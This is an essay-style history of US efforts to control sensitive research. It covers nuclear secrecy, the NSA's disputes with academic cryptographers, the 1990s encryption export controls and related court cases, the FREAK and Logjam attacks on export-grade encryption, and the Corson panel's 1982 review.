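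Parts of laser fusion stayed secret until the 1990s because they overlapped with hydrogen bomb design. KMS Industries, a Michigan laser-fusion company, faced legal threats, blocked patents and mounting debts as it fought for the right to continue. Scienceline's report on a talk by the historian Alex Wellerstein attributes the venture's failure to secrecy, Cold War paranoia and intense rivalries, but also to the limits of the technology. Secrecy therefore burdened a private research programme, but the programme might have failed anyway.

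Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, describes a boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge that kept shifting. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of the book in Physics Today, says the peaceful atom "could all too easily be turned toward militaristic ends". Scientists who worked near the boundary had trouble knowing what they could say.

In August 1953 Norway held an open conference on reactors, and American officials had to declassify some data so that their delegates could contribute. A British delegate reported that Alvin Weinberg, a leading American reactor physicist, was extremely cautious about security and was horrified to find how much American information the Europeans already had.

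Secrecy also slowed work inside the programme. The Manhattan Project told each person only what the job required. Quist writes that this policy significantly delayed work in at least one case and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Secrecy kept the public from debating some of the largest nuclear decisions. In October 1949 scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission warned against developing the hydrogen bomb. James Conant and others wrote that nobody should ever produce such a weapon, because there was no natural limit to its power. The government kept their report secret until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that an open debate might well have delayed the decision without endangering the country, and that secrecy removed a chance to negotiate a ban. It is uncertain whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to one, but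 the government kept citizens from hearing a moral and strategic argument that did not depend on bomb designs.

In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary tried, through her Openness Initiative, to release much of the information that no longer needed protection. According to Secrecy News (2021), some groups wanted environmental information, others wanted data on the weapons stockpile, and laser-fusion scientists wanted information about the technology of their own field. The disclosures were unprecedented, but their lasting effect was limited.

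Reviewers still err towards secrecy. The National Security Archive suspects that they cut too much from one report on the Nth Country Experiment, where they seem to have blacked out even the choice of an implosion design, which another released report discusses openly. In *To the Grave*, a Los Angeles Review of Books essay on Wellerstein's book, Roebke (2021) writes that the government regularly produces about three times as many classified records as unclassified ones and spends roughly $20 billion a year on classification. These figures cover all government secrecy, most of it outside the nuclear field, but they suggest how much there is to review.

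### What made nuclear control feasible

Officials could control nuclear weapons even when the knowledge leaked, because a bomb needs materials that are scarce and very hard to make. The workforce that built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, peaked at 45,000. A country cannot easily hide an industry of that size or build it quickly, so governments could watch for reactors, enrichment plants and purchases of special equipment. If a country could buy enough plutonium or enriched uranium, as MacKenzie and Spinardi feared after the Soviet collapse, much more would depend on the secrecy of designs and on the skill needed to build a bomb.

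Nuclear secrecy was easier to enforce because few laboratories and few people were involved. The United States had two laboratories that designed nuclear explosives and, by one insider's estimate in the late 1980s, about fifty good designers, few enough for a government to check their backgrounds and keep track of them. Because there were also few laboratories abroad, the United States could extend its secrecy to other countries. In 1960 American officials asked the Netherlands and West Germany to classify their centrifuge research, and by the following March both had agreed. But one well-placed person could undo such an arrangement. Dennis notes press reports that Pakistan obtained its knowledge of enrichment through A. Q. Khan, who had worked at the European enrichment company Urenco.

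Nuclear weapons also had one main customer, the American government. It paid for the research, owned the bombs and did not want to sell them, so secrecy lost it no sales. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites two experts who see a sharp difference from AI, because the nuclear field has no equivalent to the public release of a powerful general-purpose product. Even in the nuclear field, control became harder in the 1960s, when companies took up centrifuges and laser fusion and wanted to patent and sell what they found. Officials could no longer enforce secrecy simply by instructing their own laboratories.

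## How did the NSA and academic cryptographers settle who could publish?

The government had none of the physical controls over cryptography that it had over the bomb. A country could use a cipher from an American journal with only a programmer and a computer, without needing a material such as plutonium. This hardly mattered until about 1970, because the NSA had what Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, called a near-monopoly on the subject in the United States. Then companies began to want encryption for their computers. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Stanford University researchers, published "New Directions in Cryptography", which introduced public-key cryptography to the world.

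### What the NSA feared

A traditional cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so two people must share the key before they can write to each other. Governments can deliver keys securely to their own embassies and ships, but thousands of strangers on a computer network cannot easily do the same. In public-key cryptography, each person has two related keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the owner's private key can unscramble it. The report of the House Committee on Government Operations compares this to a mailbox with two combinations. The owner tells everyone the combination for putting letters in but keeps the one for taking them out secret.

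Diffie and Hellman's paper also showed how two strangers can agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 23 and 5. The first person secretly picks 3, raises 5 to the third power, divides the result by 23 and announces the remainder, 10. The second secretly picks 7, does the same and announces 17. The first then raises 17 to the third power, the second raises 10 to the seventh, and both divide by 23 and get the remainder 14. The eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 10 and 17, but not 3, 7 or 14. With numbers this small, anyone can find the secrets by trial and error. Finding them appears to be difficult when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and the method's security depends on that difficulty.

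Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon devised another public-key system, RSA. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977. The three offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it, according to a history of the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

The NSA thought open research threatened both of its jobs, breaking foreign codes and protecting American ones. Foreign governments might adopt better ciphers from American journals or learn from them that their own were weak. An outsider might also publish an idea that helped someone break an American code. Boak, an NSA official whose lectures to new staff were then secret, thought the danger to American codes was the less likely of the two, but the damage could last a long time. Wallerstein (1982), in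 *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reported that some American code machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing equipment to last until 2030.

Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in the summer of 1977, did not at first see why professors cared about encryption. He later recalled that almost nobody except governments and drug dealers was buying it. He went to California to ask, and researchers there told him that commercial computers would soon need protection that the government was not going to provide. Hellman thought that weak commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security.

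### A letter from an NSA employee

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on information theory. He said the institute and its authors might be breaking the law, because federal arms export rules covered technical articles on encryption. Meyer, a member of the institute, gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

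To avoid trouble, Hellman had already asked NSA staff which topics he should leave alone, but they would not tell him. He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. Schwartz thought he could, because neither the rules on classified documents nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prevent publishing unclassified cryptography research. The government might argue that giving a talk amounted to exporting arms, but it was unclear whether that argument would survive a free-speech challenge. Hellman remembered Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him if he was prosecuted, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

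This advice came three days before the symposium, which opened at Cornell University on October 10. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers. Schwartz recommended against it, because Stanford might have trouble justifying their legal costs and a long court case would hurt a student more than a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman read their papers, and the government did nothing.

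In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas from private researchers. The office thought compulsory review before publication might be lawful if the government drew the rules precisely and gave authors procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, which stayed inside the government until a House subcommittee put it on the public record in February 1980.

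That same month the State Department tried to clarify the rules. It said the rules did not cover basic theory or require authors to get approval before publishing in the United States. But they did cover algorithms with an advanced cryptologic use, and researchers needed approval to disclose technical data to foreigners at a conference. A mathematician could therefore publish an algorithm in an American journal that foreigners could buy, yet might need approval to explain it to a foreign colleague.

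### Two secrecy orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device for protecting computers from intruders. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office issued a secrecy order under which Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how the device worked. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal.

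Davida could hardly have kept the secret. Several students were in his office when he first heard of the order by telephone, and they overheard the call. His department might have sent the technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. The order still required him to name the people he had sent the report to, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it.

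The patent office issued another order at about the same time, against three inventors in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October.

Inman blamed middle managers for the first order, which covered material that had already appeared in print. He had approved the Seattle order himself. His senior staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" when in doubt. The NSA then began requiring a board of senior employees to agree before it asked for a secrecy order. It also reviewed its old orders, and by March 1980 only seven were in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old. Boak conceded in his lectures that the agency had sometimes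 insisted on secrecy for trivial devices.

Inman also said there would have been no secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal. He was right about the law, but this made the orders a poor way to protect secrets, because they did not apply to researchers who wanted to make their work public.

Inman wanted to give the NSA broader power through a law for cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration cared about academic freedom. According to Boak, the nuclear comparison also failed because the public saw no comparable danger in cryptography. The House committee looked for any legal basis for treating private cryptographic ideas as born secret and found "no shred of evidence" for one.

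### Who should pay for the research?

Most serious academic work on cryptography depended on government money, which gave the NSA another possible way to influence it. In 1975 a researcher told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of basic science, that only the NSA could legally support cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 Boak and another NSA official visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over the field. NSF officials replied that they had already checked, but agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals. Fred Weingarten, who ran the programme, would not accept "Don't support this but I can't tell you why" as a review.

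This kind of review could not reliably identify dangerous research in advance. The NSA had already read and approved the proposal for the grant Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the internal history, the proposal's wording was so general that the agency missed the threat.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the results openly would probably do serious harm to national security, and suggested that the researchers talk to the NSA about funding instead. In August an NSF official told Adleman that the foundation would not fund parts of his project, explaining only that this was an "interagency matter". Inman telephoned the next day to offer NSA money, but Adleman refused it. He feared that the agency might classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected, and that he would have no due process.

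After the dispute reached the newspapers, the foundation funded both men. Adleman's award in December 1980 required him to report any result that might need classification and to hold it back for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording for Rivest's grant. It considered the condition unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA for comment when it sent them to other experts. They negotiated a milder version, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. The NSA started a small programme of unclassified grants but did not become the only source of money.

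### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had meanwhile tried persuasion. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director and asked for a "dialogue" with universities. The American Council on Education, an association of colleges, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

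The members had no security clearances and did not ask for any. The general counsel told them they would have to take on faith that publication could sometimes endanger the country, and they provisionally agreed. In May they voted seven to one to consider some form of prior restraint. By September nobody had given them the Justice Department's opinion on whether such restraint was constitutional, though the House subcommittee had already published it.

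The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge for itself how much secrecy was needed. A draft from that autumn would have let an advisory committee recommend that the government try to stop a paper, but the final scheme left that out. Wallerstein describes the procedure as follows:

1. The NSA consults the scientific societies and announces which research areas it wants to see.
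2. Authors in those areas send the agency their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. The agency replies promptly. If it wants changes, cuts or a delay, it explains why "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can go to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal decide what to do. Neither has to take part in the scheme or follow the advice.

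By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The reviews placed little burden on researchers, since they ran alongside the journal's own and researchers still decided whether to publish. They also let the agency explain specific worries to individual authors, which it had refused to do when Hellman asked what to avoid.

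Davida represented the IEEE's Computer Society in the group and was the only member to reject the plan. In a minority report he argued against any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems, and he had told Congress that cheap microprocessors could turn an almost abstract idea into a machine overnight. He also feared that voluntary review would be the first step towards compulsory review. After watching a meeting, another cryptographer, Cipher Deavours, complained that few members knew anything about cryptology and that some had consulted for the NSA.

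The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough, might slip through and do great damage. Journals received manuscripts at the same time as the agency, so outside experts could read such a paper before the agency had finished reviewing it. The record of 46 papers cannot show what an ambitious researcher would have done with a major result that the agency wanted to suppress, because it covers authors who chose to cooperate, in years when few papers alarmed anyone.

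Wallerstein also doubted that other fields could copy the scheme. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as the researchers did and used it every day, so it could judge a paper's possible effects. In most sciences, no government office has that expertise, and there are far too many papers to read.

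Cryptography soon became a larger field. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the review lasted about a decade, until, in Inman's words, it "fell apart" as uses for encryption multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research. Both accounts may be right if the NSA kept accepting papers for review after much of the field had stopped sending them.

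### The Xerox paper

In 1989 Merkle, by then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote a paper on fast encryption that did not need expensive equipment. Xerox showed it to the government through a compulsory process, while seeking a licence to export a program. In *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Markoff (1989) reports that Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper.

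Merkle had already given copies to several colleagues for comment. One of them, annoyed at the restriction, passed the paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. Gilmore sent it over a computer network to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Merkle told the recipients that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Gilmore had broken no criminal law, and Xerox decided not to sue.

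Gilmore said people close to Xerox had told him that the company feared losing business with the NSA. A Xerox vice president denied this and called it an ordinary business decision. It is hard to establish who was right, but the dispute shows a weakness in voluntary review. A professor could ignore the NSA's advice with little risk, but a company that needed export licences or government contracts had reasons to follow it. The NSA told Markoff that it approved about 93 percent of the papers it saw, but this figure excludes any that employers shelved.

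### What the secret discoveries cost

The NSA had more reason to be upset in 1976 than Diffie and Hellman knew, because cryptographers at GCHQ, its British counterpart, had already invented public-key cryptography. According to a textbook carried by O'Reilly, James Ellis wrote an internal report on it in 1970, Clifford Cocks followed in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson wrote reports in 1974 and 1976. Cocks had found what is now called RSA, and Williamson had found the key exchange now named after Diffie and Hellman.

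Secrecy kept these ideas from the public for only a few years. Diffie and Hellman published the general concept six years after Ellis's report, and the RSA system appeared four years after Cocks's. Insiders also misjudged how close the outsiders were. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis wrote in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make the concept work. They found a way a month later, and in October an NSA official wrote a memo with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

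GCHQ nevertheless kept quiet until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. When Diffie visited him in 1982 and asked how he had invented the method, Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. By then the secrecy could protect little except the fact that GCHQ had invented it first. The three men went without public credit for most of their careers. The harm to everyone else is harder to measure, since few businesses had computer networks to protect in the early 1970s. But nobody could begin to develop the idea publicly until someone rediscovered it.

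The other secret concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. Banks and other businesses used it too. The NSA had advised IBM on the design and persuaded it to shorten the key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. According to the internal NSA history, the agency wanted 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. Hellman and others suspected that the NSA had also planted a hidden weakness.

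According to the National Research Council, some of the NSA's changes seem to have strengthened the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people then knew. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ, which can reveal information about the key. IBM could not explain the changes to its critics. Walter Tuchman, one of IBM's designers, told a government workshop that the company had inadvertently used classified design principles and that the NSA had asked it not to reveal them.

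Two academics in Israel, Eli Biham and Shamir, rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, another of the IBM designers, later confirmed that his team had known about it since 1974. The secret lasted about sixteen years, much longer than Britain's, during which the NSA may have used the attack against foreign ciphers. But designers elsewhere could not test their own ciphers against it. The silence also hurt the government's reputation, because outsiders could not tell an improvement from sabotage, and the shortened key gave them good reason for suspicion.

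### Inman's second thoughts

Inman later concluded that publication had done less damage than he had feared. Foreign governments and companies took up the new methods much more slowly than the NSA had expected, so it lost less intelligence. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he told Corrigan-Gibbs. Hellman pointed out that even people who used strong encryption often made mistakes that let an agency read their messages. Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's own history centre, agrees that "the cryptologic world did not end". Voluntary review deserves little of the credit for limiting the damage, since the most important papers were out before it began.

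Inman also changed his mind about what to protect. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, he said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' information as well as the government's. Hellman had argued something similar in 1977.

Hellman later criticized his own motives in the dispute. He recalled that he had stopped asking what was right and listened to his ego, believing he would never have a bigger effect on society. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, thinks this is common. Researchers who make a breakthrough want people to know about it, so they are not neutral judges of whether to publish.

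## What did the encryption export controls of the 1990s achieve?

Researchers could ignore the NSA's advice under voluntary review, but anyone who exported encryption software without a licence risked prosecution. Through the 1990s the government used export licensing to slow the spread of strong encryption, and three Americans sued over the rules.

### How an export rule reaches knowledge

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president decide what counts as a weapon for export purposes. In the early 1990s the State Department's Munitions List included software that keeps information secret, alongside tanks, radar and body armour. Exporting such software required a licence.

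Officials also interpreted "export" broadly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that officials had found one programmer in violation of the rules for posting an encryption program on the internet. In December 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Ordinary encryption software was no longer legally classed as a weapon, but most of it still needed a licence. Commerce's rules expressly counted posting it online as an export, unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it.

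An export can also take place entirely inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the Commerce Department rules as of August 2026, uses the term "deemed export" for showing or explaining controlled technology to a foreign national in the country. For example, an engineer in Ohio who describes a controlled process to a Brazilian colleague there is treated as having exported it to Brazil.

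### The same code in a book and on a disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether the export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book contains several ciphers in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Officials replied that they did not. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and officials said it was a "defense article". After two unsuccessful appeals within the department, he sued.

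In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the Munitions List, so he considered only Karn's constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protects source code. But he found that the government was restricting the disk because it could help foreigners hide their messages, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. The Supreme Court allows such a restriction if it serves an important government interest and limits speech no more than necessary.

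Karn argued that the restriction was pointless because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to weigh that argument, which he considered a challenge to the president's foreign policy. He also thought it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

The distinction between printed code and code on a disk has some basis, since ready-made code helps unskilled users most, but a foreign government could pay someone to type in the printed version. An appeals court sent Karn's case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the rules. The department told Karn that his disk was still export-controlled.

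### What the courts decided about code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had a similar dispute over his own program. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and to show why, he wrote Snuffle, which turns a hash function into an encryption system.

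The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, an explanation of it in English, and his academic paper. He sued in February 1995. That June officials said the rules did not restrict the paper after all.

Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. She later struck down the State Department's rules, and then the Commerce Department's, as prior restraints. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and that the government was therefore requiring scientists to get a licence before they published.

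The judges objected most to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had ninety days to decide, but the deadline did not apply if they referred the application to the president. Applicants who were refused could not challenge the decision in court. Under this reasoning, the judges might have upheld a licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal.

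The majority also stressed that its decision was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expression, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Judge T. G. Nelson, who dissented, thought source code was mainly a tool. He argued that most people who download encryption software want to protect their messages and have no interest in discussing the code.

The opinion lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed the rules before that hearing, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel.

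Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he thought the new rules were still too strict. According to an announcement on the Politech mailing list, cryptographers had to send their software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the rules. He said officials did not want an e-mail every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return to court if he faced a concrete threat of enforcement, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003).

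Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who taught a course on computers and the law, won a ruling that was not withdrawn. He wanted to post his own encryption programs on the course website. He also worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 Commerce officials decided that he needed a licence to export four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled software.

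A trial judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that encryption source code was too functional to count as protected speech. In April 2000 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

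The appeals judges did not rule the export controls unconstitutional. They said that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government must show the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction would reduce it. The evidence before them did not settle this, so they told the trial judge to consider Junger's claims under the new rules. As a result, none of the three cases produced a lasting appellate ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code.

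### What a university can share today

The current Commerce rules exempt most published information, whoever produced it. A result counts as published if anyone can get it and share it without restriction, for instance through a library, an open conference or a public website. Researchers can also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if they intend to make it public.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has a separate exemption for results that are not yet public, if they come from fundamental research and the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A sponsor may still check a paper for its own confidential information or delay it briefly to protect a patent, but the exemption does not apply if the sponsor can veto publication. Berkeley Lab, a government-funded research laboratory, warns its staff that they also lose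 the exemption if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members.

Universities depend on these exemptions because their laboratories employ many foreign students and researchers. Without them, a professor might need a licence to discuss an unpublished result with a foreign student. But the fundamental research exemption covers only what the research produces. If a company gives a laboratory controlled technology, the laboratory may still need a licence to show it to foreign members.

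If scientists or their employer decide to restrict a dangerous result, it can lose the exemption and become subject to export rules. The scientists might then need a licence to share it privately with a trusted colleague from abroad, although they could have published it without one. Voluntary review by the US government doesn't cause this problem, as long as the researchers release the work in line with that review and any resulting controls.

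Encryption software remains a partial exception. Publishing its source code online exempts it from the export rules only if the publisher meets additional requirements. As in Karn's case, the rules still exempt encryption source code printed in a book but can cover the same code on a disk.

### Export-grade encryption

Companies could get permission to export weak encryption much more easily than strong encryption, so many built weak options into their products. These "export-grade" options included ciphers with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. A thousand computers that could each test a million keys a second would try all of them in about 18 minutes, but would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key.

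The rules also limited public-key encryption. In RSA, the public key includes a number that the key's owner makes by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key, so the number has to be very large. Export-grade RSA used 512-bit numbers, about 155 digits long. Officials considered this strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

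Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA had pursued a similar balance in the 1970s. It wanted encryption that would protect people and companies from everyone except "a country with a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes". Such a balance is hard to maintain because computers keep getting faster. By 2015, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of books on internet security, an attacker could break a 512-bit key within hours for as little as $100.

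Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading without licences. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for several years, though even a conviction could not have removed the program from foreign computers. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while government agencies held copies of the keys. Few people bought telephones that used it. Foreign customers in particular had little reason to choose a product that the American government could unlock. When the Commerce Department took over licensing in 1996, it similarly made exceptions for some "key recovery" products, which give someone besides the user a way to recover the keys.

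That year, the National Research Council recommended that the government relax the controls gradually but not abolish them, and that it let companies export 56-bit encryption easily. Its report also noted that companies said they had good reason not to criticize the licensing system in public, because they depended on the officials who ran it. In January 2000 the government went further than the council had proposed and let companies sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a technical review.

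### What intelligence did the controls preserve?

Reuters writes in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (The Jerusalem Post) that the government "tried and ultimately failed" to control many advanced encryption programs. That fairly describes how the policy ended, but the government had not expected to keep strong encryption from foreigners forever, and a delay of several years could still have been valuable.

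William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, set out the government's case in a sworn statement for Karn's lawsuit. He said that intercepting foreign communications was essential to national defense, and that the spread of encryption products would help intelligence targets deny the United States access to vital information. A State Department official added that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption too. Karn did not dispute that this intelligence was important.

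The claim is plausible because many people use whatever security comes with their software. A foreign official who used an export-grade American browser had encryption that the NSA could probably break, even if stronger programs were available elsewhere. The controls would have worked less well against a target careful enough to look for PGP.

Neither statement included a figure for how much intelligence the controls preserved, and Richey declined to examine the question. Inman said foreigners encrypted less than the NSA had feared because demand was low. Low demand would have limited the use of encryption even without export controls. The controls may well have preserved useful access for several years, but the public record does not show how much.

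### The cost arrived in 2015

After the rules that had produced export-grade encryption ended, many website operators left the weak options in place so that old software could still connect. In 2015, researchers found two ways to exploit them.

When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website's server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server chooses one. The attack known as FREAK interferes with this exchange as follows:

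1. The browser asks for ordinary, strong RSA encryption.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. A server that still supports the old option replies with a 512-bit key.
4. The browser should reject this key because it never asked for one, but a programming error makes it accept.
5. The attacker, who has broken the key, can read the connection or impersonate the website.

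*FREAK*, the discoverers' bug report, notes that a server typically kept the same 512-bit key for some time. An attacker could therefore break the key once and use it against many visitors.

DigiCert (2015), a company that issues website certificates, reported that on March 6, 2015, 36.7 percent of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were 9.5 percent of the million most popular sites. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable.

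The other attack, Logjam, exploited the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker could again make the server use an export-grade option. This time the flaw was in the design of the protocol. The server signed its reply, but the signature did not cover which option it had chosen, so the browser could accept a weak reply as a normal one.

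In the earlier example of the key exchange, both people divided by the prime number 23. Export-grade versions used primes of up to 512 bits, and many servers shared the same ones. Adrian and colleagues found that an attacker could do most of the computation for a given prime in advance. This took them about a week, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Just two primes accounted for 92 percent of the vulnerable popular sites, largely because one of them was built into many versions of Apache, a widely used web server program.

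Researchers found that Logjam affected 8.4 percent of the secure websites among the million most popular, and 3.4 percent of all secure web servers with trusted certificates. These figures measure exposed sites, not actual attacks. An attacker also needed a suitable position on the network and, for FREAK, a visitor with a faulty browser.

Without the export rules, there would have been much less reason to build deliberately weak options into the web's security. The rules were not the only cause, since website operators had had fifteen years to remove the old options and programmers had made their own mistakes. The weakness also affected Americans, though the rules had never stopped them from using strong encryption at home.

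Browser makers responded by refusing the short keys. David Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1 percent of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

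## What does NSDD-189 protect, and how well has it held?

The export exemption for fundamental research dates to a dispute in the early 1980s over how much the Soviet Union was learning from American science. In January 1982 Bobby Ray Inman, who had left the NSA to become deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that a "workable and just balance" between science and national security was hard to find. According to Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, the speech set off widespread discussion. Corson chaired a panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study whether the country needed tighter controls on scientific communication.

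### The Corson panel

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) concluded that the Soviet Union was getting a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But when its panel examined the most serious cases, nobody could show it a documented example that came directly from open scientific communication. More had leaked through legal equipment purchases, spying, companies that broke trade laws, and foreign buyers who passed technology on.

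This evidence was limited because a weapons designer who took an idea from a journal would leave little trace. The panel accepted that a substantial volume of information had reached the Soviet Union through open science, but doubted that it helped the Soviet military much in the near term. Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and Soviet secrecy made it hard for them to learn from the Soviet scientists who read American work.

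The panel worried more about know-how, the practical techniques people learn through long experience in a laboratory. The scientific idea behind a microchip is of little use without knowing how to make one, which a visitor might learn by spending a year with a research team. University laboratories were doing more work that involved such know-how as they moved closer to industry. If the panel was right, censoring papers would not have protected the knowledge that most needed protection.

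The panel also argued that secrecy would delay the discovery of errors and drive good researchers and students out of the fields that mattered most to defense. Its main example of the benefits of openness was the transistor. In the early 1950s, American companies could freely learn how transistors worked, and the panel credited this with much of the country's later lead in electronics. It recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead of rivals, over security by secrecy.

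The panel therefore proposed that the government leave university research alone, whether basic or applied, unless it involved a technology that met all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is advancing quickly, and basic science in the field soon leads to applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of processing or production.
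3. Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other friendly country that could supply the information protects it equally well.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because a single laboratory in a country with looser rules would rule out controls, however dangerous the technology is.

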